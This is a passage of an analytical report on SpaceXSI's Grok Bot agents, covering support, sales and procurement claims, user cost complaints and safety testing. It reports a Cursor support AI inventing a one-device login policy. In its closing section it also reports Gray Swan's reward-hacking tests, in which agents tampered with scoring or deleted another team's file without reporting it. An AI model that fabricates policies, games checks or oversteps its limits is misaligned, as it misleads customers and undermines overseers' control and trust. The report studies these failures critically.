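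A support engineer reviewed and approved that batch. If the engineer did so within the ten minutes, they had less than three seconds per ticket, enough to check the list and the message but not to read 204 complaints. That is reasonable when everyone has the same problem. It is riskier when a customer mentions the outage and then asks for a refund, because the Bot may close the ticket after answering only the first point. An engineer could reduce that risk by reading a sample and pulling out any ticket that raises a second issue.

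### The published figures

SpaceXSI's figures measure different things, and some are estimates.

| Figure | What it measures | What SpaceXSI compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| 175% more tickets | Support tickets received by the combined team | An earlier level, stated without a number or date beside it |
| No new hires | People the combined team had to recruit | The hiring it might otherwise have done |
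| 200 hires avoided | The company's guess at how many more people it "might have hired" | An imagined team without Grok Bot |
| $0.20 to $0.30 per ticket | The lowest cost at which it has resolved tickets, after minor optimizations | A flat $1 to $4 per resolution for traditional AI support tools |
| 204 tickets in about ten minutes | One incident on 18 September | Hours of individual replies, or a bulk macro |

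The 175% increase means 2.75 times as many tickets. The rise reflects new demand if SpaceXSI counted both teams' tickets from the start, but if it started from one team's tickets, the merger itself accounts for part of the rise. For instance, if each team had received 1,000 tickets a week, combining them would alone produce a 100% increase, and the second team would have brought its own staff to answer its tickets.

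The estimate of 200 avoided hires is easier to check. If staffing had to grow in proportion to tickets, a 175% increase in tickets would require 200 more people only if the team already had about 114. A team of 40 would have needed 70 more. The estimate is therefore plausible for a fairly large support department but high for a small one.

### What "without adding headcount" means

The case study came only 39 days after the merger. Few companies could recruit and train 200 support agents that quickly, so a team without AI might also have hired nobody in that time, though its customers would have waited longer. The lack of hiring would be stronger evidence that the AI helped if the team's backlog also didn't grow.

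Even so, the claim probably reflects a real saving, because it is hard to see how the same people could deal with 2.75 times as many tickets in a few weeks unless software did much of the work. The incident on 18 September shows one way software could do this.

It is less certain how much of the saving came from Grok Bot, because Cursor already used AI before adopting it. Suppose the earlier AI handled 80 of every 100 customer tickets and people handled the other 20. A 175% increase would bring the total to 275 tickets, and people would have to handle 55 of them if the AI's share stayed the same. To keep their load at 20, the AI's share would have to rise to about 93%. That would be a substantial improvement, but a smaller one than going from no automation to 93%.

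Counts of tickets and hires also don't measure whether the answers were right. A customer who gets a useless reply may give up, and the ticket then looks the same as one where the problem was solved. A company could compare how often customers write again about the same problem within a week of a reply from the Bot and within a week of one from a person. It could also have a support engineer grade a random sample of replies without knowing who wrote them. Customer satisfaction scores would help, although people who have given up rarely fill in surveys.

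If Grok Bot answers the password questions, support staff have more time for hard problems. But their days could also become more tiring, even with fewer tickets, if all that remains is hard problems and angry customers. We can't tell from a constant headcount which of these happened, or whether staff worked a lot of overtime.

Demand has kept growing since the case study. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports from SpaceX's earnings call that Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users in early October, twice as many as in September. So a support team that still hadn't grown by the end of the year would be stronger evidence than one that hadn't grown by 22 September. SpaceXSI's accounting staff make a more modest claim for their own Bots. According to Bains and colleagues, those Bots let the department take on more work without increasing headcount "at the same rate", which allows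 for some hiring.

### What a ticket costs

The lowest cost in SpaceXSI's range, $0.20, is a fifth of the cheapest flat fee it quotes for other tools. This comparison favors Grok Bot because it sets the company's best result against competitors' ordinary prices. A buyer needs the average cost including failures, because Grok Bot uses up allowance even when it fails, while a tool that charges per resolution normally charges nothing for a failure.

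Staff time may matter more than either price. At $30 an hour, a minute of an employee's time costs $0.50. If a Bot resolves a ticket for $0.25 but an employee spends a minute checking it, the total is $0.75. With two minutes of checking, the total is $1.25, more than a competitor's $1 resolution that needs no checking. The saving is therefore largest on tickets that nobody checks, but wrong answers on those tickets are also the most likely to reach the customer.

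SpaceXSI adds that customers' plans already include this usage. But at $0.25 each, 10,000 tickets would take up $2,500 of usage, so a busy support team could well have to buy extra.

The price may also change. On 1 November, a user asked Elon Musk to reset a Grok Bot allowance that had run out four days early. Musk replied that the cost of serving Grok Bot "was unsustainably high relative to revenue", Osmonbekov reported. If SpaceXSI calculated its cost per ticket from customer prices, which may not cover the company's expenses, higher prices or smaller allowances would raise that figure.

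Costs could also fall, as Cursor (2026) promised when the acquisition closed that access to SpaceX's computing power would bring customers more capable models at lower cost. A company considering Grok Bot for support would do best to test it on a few hundred of its own tickets and calculate the total cost, including staff time, per customer whose problem it solved.

### The login rule that Cursor's AI invented

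Cursor had a well-known failure with AI support in April 2025, more than a year before SpaceX bought it. A customer noticed that logging in to Cursor on one computer ended the session on another, and emailed to ask why. An AI agent signing as "Sam" replied that Cursor allowed only one device per subscription as a security feature, but Cursor had no such rule.

Programmers often work on several computers, so a one-device limit would have been a serious restriction. The customer posted about the reply on Reddit, where other users believed the rule and some said they were canceling their subscriptions. A Cursor employee then replied that no such policy existed and that a "front-line AI support bot" had given a wrong answer.

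Truell apologized on the forum Hacker News and said the company had refunded the customer. Cursor had made a change to improve the security of login sessions, and it had logged some users out by mistake. Truell also said Cursor would now label AI replies to support emails. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, called the incident a warning for every company considering replacing workers with automation.

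The invented answer did damage because it was believable. Software companies often limit devices, the rule explained exactly what the customer had seen, and the human name gave the customer less reason to doubt it. If the reply had been "I don't know, so I've asked an engineer", the customer would have been annoyed about a bug but would have had no reason to think Cursor had changed its subscription terms.

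### Whether the new setup would prevent it

Grok Bot's connection to Linear addresses part of the cause. If an engineer had already reported the session fault there, the Bot could find the true explanation and would have less need to guess. If nobody had reported it yet, as often happens in the first hours after a faulty update, the Bot would be in much the same position as Sam.

In the trial stage, an engineer would have seen the invented rule in an internal note before the customer could. This check is a strong safeguard, but it weakens as the Bot starts to send replies without approval. Auto-review doesn't fully replace the engineer's check, because it may approve a polite reply to the right customer even if the policy in the reply is false.

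eesel's *Grok Bot explained* raises the same concern about Grok Bot and support queues. Its author, who has put AI agents on live support work, recalls a bot inventing an answer in a real customer's ticket after a search of the company's help articles found nothing. eesel sells a competing support product, so it has a motive to stress this danger, but Cursor's own history confirms it. Its remedy is to test a bot on old tickets before it answers new ones. SpaceXSI's period of internal notes did a similar job with live tickets, and with the advantage that the questions were current.

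The incident Bots offer the clearest improvement. In 2025, a false rule from Cursor's support AI spread on Reddit before an employee corrected it. If many customers had written in about the logouts, IncidentWatch could have spotted the cluster and alerted someone to look for the fault. Staff could then have used traces to find out why the AI gave that answer and changed its instructions.

IncidentSweep could also spread such a mistake to many more customers. Sam answered one email at a time, but a wrong explanation in an approved batch could reach 200 customers in ten minutes. The engineer who approves the batch therefore has to check the list of recipients and confirm the explanation with whoever fixed the fault.

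Cursor's promise to label AI replies is still important even with better software, because a customer who knows that an AI wrote the answer has a reason to question a surprising rule and ask for a person. Rules about money, access and account limits deserve stricter treatment than tips on using the product. A company could have its Bot quote such rules only from an approved document, with a link to it, and pass the ticket to a person if the document doesn't cover the question.

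So the new setup would make a repeat less likely and easier to detect, but a Bot that answers customers without review can still make something up.

### Evidence from other companies

The best-known independent study of AI in customer support is *Generative AI at Work*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. It covered 5,172 support employees at a large software company. During text chats with customers, an AI based on a version of GPT-3, an earlier generation of model, suggested replies that the employees could use, edit or ignore.

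The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in 2020 and 2021, so the economists could compare employees who had it with those who didn't yet. Access raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled employees became faster and better. The most experienced employees became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly, perhaps because they followed suggestions that were worse than their own ideas. Customers were also more polite and asked for a manager less often.

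Grok Bot's effect could exceed that 15%, because the older tool advised people who still conducted every conversation, while Support Bot can take over the conversation, and today's models are far more capable. The study's method is still relevant, though. It included a comparison group and measured quality as well as speed, which revealed a small decline in quality among the best employees that a ticket count would have missed.

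Klarna, a Swedish payments company, used AI to answer customers directly instead of advising employees. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of all its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time employees and that customers were as satisfied with it as with people. But in May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

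Klarna kept the assistant, and later in 2025 it said the AI was doing the work of more than 800 people. The assistant did handle most conversations, but the company still concluded that it had cut back too far on people. SpaceXSI's ticket figures could likewise be accurate without showing whether its customers get good enough help.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia had trouble estimating its workload. In July 2025, it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. In August, the bank reversed the cuts, apologized to the employees, and admitted that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs.

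SpaceXSI hasn't announced any support layoffs based on its figures, so it hasn't made the bank's mistake. But the dispute shows why a company that wants to demonstrate a saving should publish its backlog and overtime hours along with its headcount. Readers could then tell whether the Bots or the staff had handled the extra tickets.

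## Sales and procurement at SpaceXSI

SpaceXSI also uses Grok Bot to sell its products and to cut what it pays other companies. It reports more than $100,000 in procurement savings, most of which an accountant could check against invoices. Sales gains are harder to verify, because nobody knows how a deal would have gone without the Bots.

### From personal sales Bots to shared ones

SpaceXSI's salespeople first built Bots for themselves. The company's *Grok Bot for GTM* describes the Bots that one of them, Krista Letz, uses for "go-to-market" work (finding and winning customers). Overnight, a prospecting Bot goes through webinars, podcasts and posts by people at possible customers, and it has draft emails ready by morning. Each major account has a Bot that follows its calls, emails and Slack threads. Another Bot keeps the Salesforce notes current for sales forecasts. Whenever Letz corrects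 a Bot, it adds the correction to a saved skill.

Letz wrote up the setup for colleagues and then published it on X, where almost 3 million people had viewed it by 11 September, according to *Grok Bot for GTM Teams* (GTMnow, 2026). But later corrections improve only Letz's own Bots.

Wang and colleagues say the company wanted to combine the best of what individual sales reps were building and give it to the whole team. On 27 October they described three Team Bots: Account Intel Bot, Quote Bot and Deal Bot. Each does a job that already existed in the sales organization, and the people who know that job best help build and maintain the Bot. As with any Team Bot, improvements reach every rep.

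### One deal, three Bots

The three Bots cover successive parts of a sale. For example, a rep named Joan might look for new customers and end up selling 200 seats to a shipping company.

Account Intel Bot helps Joan identify prospects and prepare for conversations. A sample prompt for this kind of research in Cursor's *Grok Bot use cases* has a Bot score 25 accounts against the seller's ideal customer and recent signs of interest, name up to three contacts at each, and draft emails and LinkedIn messages. The Bot is meant to stop there so that a person reviews the drafts. In SpaceXSI's guide for sales development reps, who make the first approach to customers, Bots also prepare work that the rep sends. Joan would therefore choose the shipping company, edit the message and hold the call herself. The Bot would then update the customer's record in Salesforce.

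Quote Bot then generates a price proposal and prepares the order form. It uses CPQ ("configure, price, quote") tools, which turn products, quantities and discounts into a formal offer. Joan would decide what to offer and check the result. If Account Intel Bot had recorded 300 seats instead of 200, Quote Bot could produce an otherwise correct order form for 300 seats. Joan would catch the error by comparing the form with her own notes from the call, but not with Salesforce, which would have the same wrong number.

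The shipping company now asks for the right to cancel after six months, which the standard contract doesn't allow. The request goes to the Deal Desk, the team that handles unusual terms. Deal Bot might find similar clauses in earlier contracts and work out how much revenue SpaceXSI could lose.

Wang and colleagues write that Deal Bot helps the team "review non-standard terms and approve deals", but they do not make entirely clear whether it can approve anything itself. The Deal Desk probably makes the decision, since the company says it wants people to focus on customers and on decisions that need their judgment.

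### How Haggle Bot looks for savings

*Setting Grok Bot loose on procurement*, dated 4 September in SpaceXSI's list of posts, describes Haggle Bot, which works on the company's own spending. Haggle Bot received access to Slack, Notion, Google Drive, Gmail, the data-analysis tool Hex, and the spend-management tool Ramp. It used these systems to map about 125 active vendors.

Haggle Bot finds waste by comparing spending, contracts and usage, since a software bill alone may not show that seats are unused. For one product, it asked the IT team who had seats and when each person had last used theirs. It found 43 paid seats with no activity in 90 days and sent the names back for review and downgrade.

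Sometimes the Bot first had to find out who was responsible for a vendor. In one case it messaged the owners listed in Ramp and followed each referral until it reached engineers who knew enough to decide.

SpaceXSI has published Haggle Bot's instructions, with blanks for other companies to fill in. Under these instructions, the Bot should take internal steps before it reports, rather than offer to take them. It has more freedom inside the company than a primary Bot that waits for approval, but a person must explicitly approve anything it sends to a vendor.

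The instructions also require each finding to have a dollar figure traced to current spending data, a specific way to save the money and a reason to act now. "Renegotiate our CRM" does not qualify. In the example of a good answer, a video tool has 210 seats, 74 of which have been idle for 90 days. Cutting to 150 seats at the October renewal would save about $18,000 a year and leave 14 spare seats, and the tool's owner has confirmed the plan.

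### Who negotiates

Haggle Bot plans negotiations and drafts replies to vendors, but people decide what to send. When one software subscription came up for renewal, the Bot compared the vendor's offer with current spending and advised against options that added seats before anyone needed them. It priced alternatives, including Webex and Zoom, to gauge the company's bargaining power, then drafted a reply. Staff set the minimum quantities they wanted to keep, edited the draft and approved it.

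The published instructions suggest opening 5% to 10% below the company's internal target, but never more than 25% below the vendor's latest quote. If a vendor quotes $100,000 and the company's target is $85,000, the Bot would open between $76,500 and $80,750. Before drafting, it has to show its operator the company's walk-away price and its next two moves if the vendor refuses, counters or doesn't reply.

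Under the suggested settings, the Bot also withholds some facts from the vendor, such as how many seats the company uses and whether it has already decided to renew. Emails go out under the operator's name without mentioning an agent, so the vendor may not know that an AI wrote the first draft. SpaceXSI says staff still revise the Bot's emails for tone and how much they disclose. It doesn't say what price the vendor accepted.

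For office supplies, Haggle Bot works with Amazon Bot, a second Bot signed in to the company's Amazon account. Every Friday the office team orders equipment, snacks and hygiene products for the next group of new hires. Haggle Bot estimates the quantities from recent orders and how fast supplies run out, then compares prices at Amazon, Costco, Uline and Walmart. It can also propose an equivalent from another brand. Next it drafts an email asking the company's Amazon representative for lower prices on particular items. Once the price is settled, it passes the order back to Amazon Bot.

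SpaceXSI says Haggle Bot needs explicit approval to spend money, and the sample instructions forbid it to buy anything at all. But Amazon Bot places the order, and SpaceXSI doesn't say who approves it. A ban in one Bot's instructions doesn't apply to another Bot, so a company that copies this arrangement needs a purchase rule that covers both.

### What the $100,000 counts

SpaceXSI gives amounts for three pieces of work but doesn't show how it reached its total.

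| Work | Published saving | Period | What SpaceXSI says happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 idle seats on one product | $14,220 | Not stated | The Bot sent the names for review and downgrade |
| Unused items on another product | $85,662 | One year | Cuts lowered spending immediately |
| One equipment order | $8,486 | One order | The price fell from $14,629 to $6,143 |
| The software renewal | None | None | Staff approved a reply to the vendor |

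The three amounts add up to $108,368. Without the equipment order, the total is $99,882, just short of the $100,000 headline figure. Unless SpaceXSI is counting savings it didn't itemize, it passed $100,000 only by adding a one-time reduction to a yearly one. A day earlier, SpaceXSI's announcement for large companies credited a procurement Bot, presumably the same one, with "tens of thousands of dollars" in savings. That claim may be smaller because it is older, but it would also fit the software savings alone.

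The reported savings are at different stages. SpaceXSI writes that Haggle Bot "identified" the sum, and 钛媒体 describes it as savings opportunities. The $85,662 is the most certain part, because the product was on a monthly contract and the cuts took effect immediately. The next monthly bill should have been about $7,100 lower, though the full amount takes a year to accumulate.

The $14,220 is less certain. It comes to about $331 a seat, which looks like an annual price, but SpaceXSI doesn't say how many of the 43 people gave up their seats. Some may have been on leave or may need the product only at certain times of year.

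The equipment order fell by 58%, but SpaceXSI doesn't separate the possible causes. A lower price for the same laptop stand is a clear saving. A cheaper brand may be just as good or may break sooner, and buying fewer items because the cupboard is full may only postpone the purchase. Multiplying one week's result by 52 would therefore not give a reliable estimate of annual savings.

### Whether the saving is net of costs

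SpaceXSI doesn't mention the cost of running Haggle Bot or the time staff spent on it, so the figure is probably gross. Its customer support post does give a cost per ticket.

By a rough estimate, most of the saving would remain after subscription and staff costs. The most expensive team seat now costs $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. If employees spent 15 minutes answering questions about each of the 125 vendors, that would take about 31 hours. Setting up the Bot, reviewing its findings and editing its emails might take another 100 hours. At $100 an hour, the staff time would cost about $13,100, bringing the total to about $15,500. Subtracting that from the software savings of $99,882 would leave more than $84,000 in the first year, if all the cuts went through. Use beyond the seat's allowance would reduce that amount.

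Another year of invoices would show whether later audits find more or less waste than the first. They may find less, because the first audit of a fast-growing company finds waste that has built up for some time, and the next one starts after some of it has been cleared. SpaceXSI expects them to find more, because its examples came from a short period and some waste becomes visible only as spending and usage change.

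### Invoices and comparison groups

A company can check a procurement saving by comparing the old and new invoices, provided the quantity and quality are the same. It also has to consider whether someone would have made the cut anyway. SpaceXSI argues that this kind of procurement work is often too laborious to justify doing by hand, and the 43 seats that sat idle for three months support that. SpaceXSI published no invoices, so outsiders can't check its savings, though they can copy Haggle Bot from the Bot Marketplace and try it on their own bills.

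The benefits that Wang and colleagues put first are shared, up-to-date knowledge and the chance to delegate larger parts of a deal. Invoices don't show these benefits, and rising revenue wouldn't prove them, because demand for Grok Bot was growing quickly anyway.

Personal impressions are even weaker evidence. In SpaceXAI's August launch post, a salesperson reported feeling "2-3x more efficient" because a Bot did the work without their review. The estimate has no baseline, and part of the time saved comes from skipping checks. If the Bot makes a mistake, someone may have to spend that time correcting it later.

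Salesforce (2025) reported that its agents helped its own sellers create quotes 75% faster. OpenAI says an internal assistant makes its average sales rep 20% more productive, or about one extra day a week. Both companies have a product to promote, but software can at least record how long a quote takes. SpaceXSI could measure Quote Bot the same way, from a rep's request to a correct order form. OpenAI's figure appears to describe time saved, which doesn't necessarily bring in more sales.

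SpaceXSI could test whether the Bots help win deals by giving them to half its reps first and comparing the two groups. A Team Bot's owner can limit it to chosen people, which makes this split possible. The trial would have to be long, because it would need many deals and a large contract can take months to sign. If one group won 24 of 100 deals and the other won 20, chance could easily explain the difference. The sales post appeared only 29 days after Team Bots launched. SpaceXSI would also need to compare the discounts and contract terms each group agreed to, because a rep can close a deal faster by giving too much away.

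## What outside users and testers report

Several people outside SpaceXSI say Grok Bot does useful work, but even some of its fans struggle to predict what it will cost. Most of these accounts date from the beta. They come from people who chose to post online, so they describe individual customers' experiences but don't show how common those experiences are.

### A company of 21 Bots

On 12 November, 钛媒体 retold the experience of a Reddit user who isn't a programmer and ran a few social media accounts and a small content business. A few weeks earlier, the user had started asking Grok Bot to research topics, write articles and schedule posts.

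They ended up with 21 Bots arranged like a company. A general manager Bot took the user's instructions, assigned the work and reported back. It oversaw four researchers, an editor-in-chief, a writer, a proofreader, a copyright checker, a designer and a video editor, along with Bots for advertising, sales, finance and administration. One Bot created and modified the others, a second audited changes to the system, and a third managed usage and costs. Each Bot had its own work standards, and all followed a shared set of rules.

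The user thought the work was fairly good, but the Bots ran up extra charges on top of their Ultra plan, about $180 in one day and $325 over the month. The user had a Bot for cost management but still couldn't tell how much each Bot had spent. They suspected that the Bots used much of the allowance to talk to each other, hand over tasks and reread the company rules. They asked other Reddit users whether two or three Bots, each handling a whole workflow, would be better.

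The suspicion is plausible, because messages between Bots count toward the allowance. If an article passes from a researcher to a writer, a proofreader and a copyright checker, four Bots have to read the rules and at least some of the earlier work. A single Bot could keep the same material in one conversation. But the retold account has no breakdown of usage, and more than half of the month's extra charges came from a single day. A runaway job could explain that just as well as the number of Bots.

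Two or three Bots would probably be enough for a business of this size. A separate checker is worth paying for where a mistake, such as a copyright problem, would be expensive, because it doesn't start from the writer's assumptions. The user could test this by giving both arrangements the same five articles and comparing the usage and the corrections each article needed.

### Why long conversations cost more

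The customer who used 99% of a week's allowance in three days started the beta thread *Grok Bot Ultra users*. According to a reply there, Grok Bot charges for the work a Bot does, not the number of messages. That work includes using tools and the browser, and rereading the conversation at every turn. According to the customer's records, they used about 284 million tokens on the second and third days, roughly 84% of which were "cache reads", meaning text the model had already processed and was reading again.

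If a Bot rereads the whole conversation at each exchange, and each exchange adds 2,000 tokens, it reads 1.64 million tokens over 40 exchanges. Splitting the same work into four conversations of ten exchanges cuts the total to 440,000. The saving in money is proportionally smaller, because AI companies usually charge less for cached text and the user may have to repeat some background in each new conversation.

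The reply therefore recommended a fresh conversation for every task. Several people in the thread hadn't known this was possible, since the app presents each Bot as a lasting contact. Some found the button for it, and others created a group chat with only one Bot. To save money, users were recreating the separate sessions that SpaceXSI's designers had wanted to get away from.

The thread also included advice to avoid frequent routines, because one set for every 15 minutes runs 96 times a day, even if nothing has changed. Another suggestion was to have Grok Bot pass programming work to Cursor's coding agents, which drew on a separate allowance. That doesn't help customers on The X Subscription, where both products use the same weekly pool.

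### What happens when the allowance runs out

A customer on an older plan can run up extra charges without noticing. In *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand*, another thread from the beta, a customer described working past 100% of the weekly allowance, seeing no warning, and later finding the extra charges on the Cursor dashboard. Cursor's staff replied that the product was working as intended and passed on the request for a warning.

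Staff also confirmed that Grok Bot uses the weekly allowance first, then any referral or promotional credits, and finally paid on-demand usage if the customer has enabled it. Setting the on-demand limit to $0 stops charges but doesn't protect the credits. A staff member first said a $0 limit would prevent all use beyond the weekly allowance, then corrected this and advised customers to watch the meter and pause their Bots near 100%.

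Some customers in the thread reported usage that didn't follow that order. One said Grok Bot had used their credits when the weekly meter was at only 30%. Another said it had exhausted the allowance for outside models and the on-demand budget, which froze their coding automations until the end of the month. Cursor offered to check individual accounts, so these reports could reflect errors, misunderstandings or unusual plan settings.

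The charges can be large. BlitzMetrics' *Grok Bot Is a Roster, Not Four Experts* shows an account that, on 18 August, a week after the beta opened, had used all of its Grok Bot allowance and spent $358 of its $380 on-demand limit. The $358 covers on-demand use of all Cursor products, so Grok Bot may not have caused the whole charge. But the account had used only 11% of its allowance for Cursor's own models and none of its allowance for other models, so Grok Bot is the most likely cause of most of it.

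Grok Bot has no separate spending cap, as SpaceXSI confirmed in its 12 November guide for administrators, so its spending can also affect other work. If a company sets its account limit at $500 and its Bots spend $450, its programmers have only $50 left for extra coding work in Cursor. A higher limit makes more money available to the programmers but also lets the Bots spend more.

Cost reporting has improved since the beta. Cursor's staff had said that the on-demand meter didn't separate products, but according to the November guide the dashboard now does, so a company can see what Grok Bot costs as a whole. The owner of 21 Bots would still need a breakdown by Bot to decide which ones to keep.

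### The cuts to usage

Complaints grew around the time of the 1.0 release, when customers found their allowances ran out much faster. TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) describes one user who went from 56% to 100% of their allowance in an hour and another who said the cap had halved. A third estimated from their own usage that Grok Bot had become three times as expensive. Some customers were angry that nobody had told them in advance.

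Musk made his remark about "unsustainably high" costs in reply to one of these complaints, from a customer who said they didn't normally reach 100%. TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became 'unsustainably high'* took the reply as confirmation that Musk had deliberately reduced allowances. That is the natural reading, since Musk explained the change rather than denying it. The size of the cut is much less certain, because two similar-looking jobs can use very different amounts of the allowance. TechSpot also couldn't establish whether the cut affected every plan or only the cheapest.

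An earlier forum thread suggests why SpaceXSI might have wanted to cut usage. In *Is Grok Bot usage separate from Cursor plan?*, a customer paying about $20 a month for Cursor's Pro plan had records showing $69.94 of Grok Bot usage. Cursor's staff said this usage hadn't drawn on the plan's $20 credit for other models, and the customer had turned off on-demand charges. If the figure was close to what the usage cost to provide, the company was losing money on that customer.

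The pressure may continue. According to Osmonbekov, Musk told analysts in October that people were using Grok Bot more each week as it improved, which raises costs without necessarily raising revenue. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, and it can't rent out the machines it keeps for Grok Bot. Musk said the company aimed to divide its capacity equally between its own AI products and other companies.

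Beta testers' reports of how long an allowance lasted may therefore be too optimistic now. Without a published base amount, customers can't easily tell a cut in their allowance from a week of unusually heavy use. Those who depend on a routine can record how much of the allowance it uses each week, which would at least show a sudden change.

### How well it works, according to users

The favorable accounts mostly praise how easy it is to set up a group of Bots. The blog post *Two Paragraphs, Ten AI Teammates, Zero Code* describes ten Bots its author made during the beta, each starting with two paragraphs of instructions. A Listener and a Trends Scout collected signs of what frustrated people. A Domain Expert turned them into ideas, a Content Creator wrote drafts, and a Hold-up Scorer checked whether the drafts were accurate, sourced and suitable for the brand. The Bots talked to one another,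 but only a "Chief of Staff" talked to the author, who found the setup easy and fast. The drafts still went to a person for final review.

Other users liked the product but doubted they could afford to rely on it. In the Ultra thread, a subscriber who said they were "LOVING" Grok Bot had upgraded to the $300 SuperGrok Heavy plan for more usage. Two and a half days into the week, they had used 70% of their Grok Bot allowance but only 6% of their SuperGrok allowance. They wanted to choose cheaper models for simple work. The person who started the thread also wanted to use Grok Bot more, but had become hesitant to give it work. These complaints carry some weight because both people wanted the product to succeed and were already paying a lot for it.

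A London business may be a better example of regular use. 钛媒体 describes a Reddit user who helps run a photographic equipment rental and production company and is handing more of its work to Grok Bot. It presents this as a more mature approach than the 21 Bots. It also reports that many people commenting on the version 1.0 video tagged their own Bots to handle the post. This suggests that they regularly delegated small jobs, though they were probably among the product's keenest users.

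Beliūnas (2026), in *The Ultimate Guide to Grok Bot*, was less hopeful about ordinary users and predicted on 1 September that most people who tried the product would get "motion" instead of "real results", for reasons that better prompts wouldn't fix. This is an opinion about the beta, not a measurement, but the worry fits the 21-Bot company, where an audit Bot, a cost Bot and a general manager can produce a lot of activity without adding an article that people want to read.

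None of these users compared Grok Bot with another agent on the same jobs. Their accounts are good evidence that a person without programming skills can set up a group of Bots that works, but weaker evidence that the group saves money.

### What the adoption figures count

SpaceXSI said on 3 September that "thousands of organizations" had adopted Grok Bot since its launch three weeks earlier. It named three: Legora, which makes AI software for lawyers; Supermicro, which makes servers; and ServiceTitan, which sells software to building and repair contractors. It said these teams used Grok Bot every day and that the heaviest use was outside engineering.

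The announcement doesn't quote any of the three or explain which jobs they gave to Bots. An organization could count as an adopter whether it had five users or 5,000. The same post says that users had created "[millions]" of Bots, and the square brackets look like a leftover from a draft. Even if that number is right, the number of people involved is smaller, because the Reddit user's small business alone would add 21 Bots.

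The figure of 800,000 paid weekly users in early October is more informative. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, gave it to financial analysts, and a public company can face legal trouble for misleading investors. She also said businesses were the fastest-growing group. But Grok Bot comes with subscriptions that many people buy for Cursor or the Grok apps, so a "paid" user hasn't necessarily paid for Grok Bot. The count also predates the complaints about lower allowances, which may have changed how many people kept using Grok Bot.

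### Forrester's doubts about SpaceX as a supplier

A company that builds its daily work around Bots also has to consider whether their maker will be a dependable supplier. The research firm Forrester examined this after SpaceX moved to buy Cursor, in *Will Enterprises Ever Choose SpaceX's Grok And Cursor?* The piece doesn't discuss Grok Bot, so it is evidence only about the supplier.

Forrester listed four things SpaceX would need in order to win large companies as customers. One was a convincing vision of how a company could run on AI agents. Another was a platform with tools for building agents and a system for running, monitoring and governing them at scale. SpaceX would also need account teams, engineers and partners, which it lacked, to sell software to large firms and help them use it. Finally, customers would have to trust it to support its products for years, although its founder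 seemed more interested in Mars and superintelligence than in corporate software.

Forrester thought Cursor helped SpaceX most with sales, because it came with about 50,000 business customers whose programmers already used its product. Those customers give SpaceX a way into companies it couldn't easily have approached, but approval from programmers doesn't guarantee a contract for the whole firm. Cursor also had good tools for building software agents, though Forrester thought it lacked the broader system companies need to run agents for every kind of work.

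The purchase gave reasons for both trust and doubt. Spending $60 billion showed that SpaceX was serious about business software, but the deal also tied a fast-growing company to an AI unit that was rebuilding after all 11 of Musk's cofounders had left. Forrester advised technology leaders to watch SpaceX "as a signal, not a supplier" unless it filled the gaps.

SpaceX also has a considerable advantage in training its own models and owning its computing power, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of theirs. Forrester counted 555,000 Nvidia chips at its Colossus data center in Memphis. That should help SpaceX serve a product as demanding as Grok Bot, although it hasn't prevented the cuts.

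Grok Bot addresses part of the criticism by giving office workers agents for sales, finance and research, and its Enterprise plan adds controls for governing them. Forrester's doubt about long-term commitment is harder to dismiss, because customers have lost usage without warning and the AI unit has gone by three names in 2026. A business that signs a contract would do well to get its usage allowance and a notice period for changes in writing.

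### Cheating in Gray Swan's tests

Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI agent exploits a flaw in how someone measures success, finishing a task in a way that defeats its purpose. On 1 December, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It reports how often 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. SpaceXSI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Only Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often, in 62.8% of runs.

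Faisal explains that the test used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. An agent cheated if it tampered with the scoring, reached its goal in a way that undermined the goal, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

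The results are averages with wide margins of error. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Margins that wide can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 50.9%. But Grok 4.7's average could mean that it cheated about half the time in every scenario, or nearly always in half of them. The second pattern would be easier for a customer to manage, because some kinds of work would be fairly safe.

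Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which could give it a reason to favor its clients. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, has a written policy on conflicts of interest and publishes the data for each model and environment. That openness makes its figures stronger evidence than a developer's description of its own model.

The result matters to Grok Bot because SpaceXAI designed Grok 4.7 and Grok Bot to work together. SpaceXAI says in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) that it trained the model to "natively understand" the software that runs Grok Bot. The model is also good at office work, scoring 1,657 on AA Briefcase, a benchmark of office jobs lasting several hours, just behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 1,678. But a model that can do a job properly may still take a shortcut when one is available.

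Gray Swan's result doesn't show that Grok Bot cheats on half its jobs, because Gray Swan tested the model and Grok Bot may give a task to a different one. During the beta, Cursor replied in *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool* that Grok Bot was choosing between Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5. SpaceXSI's security FAQ has since named Opus 5.5, whose cheating rate in the test was less than a tenth of Grok 4.7's. Customers can't see which model they get, so they can't tell which rate better fits their own Bots.

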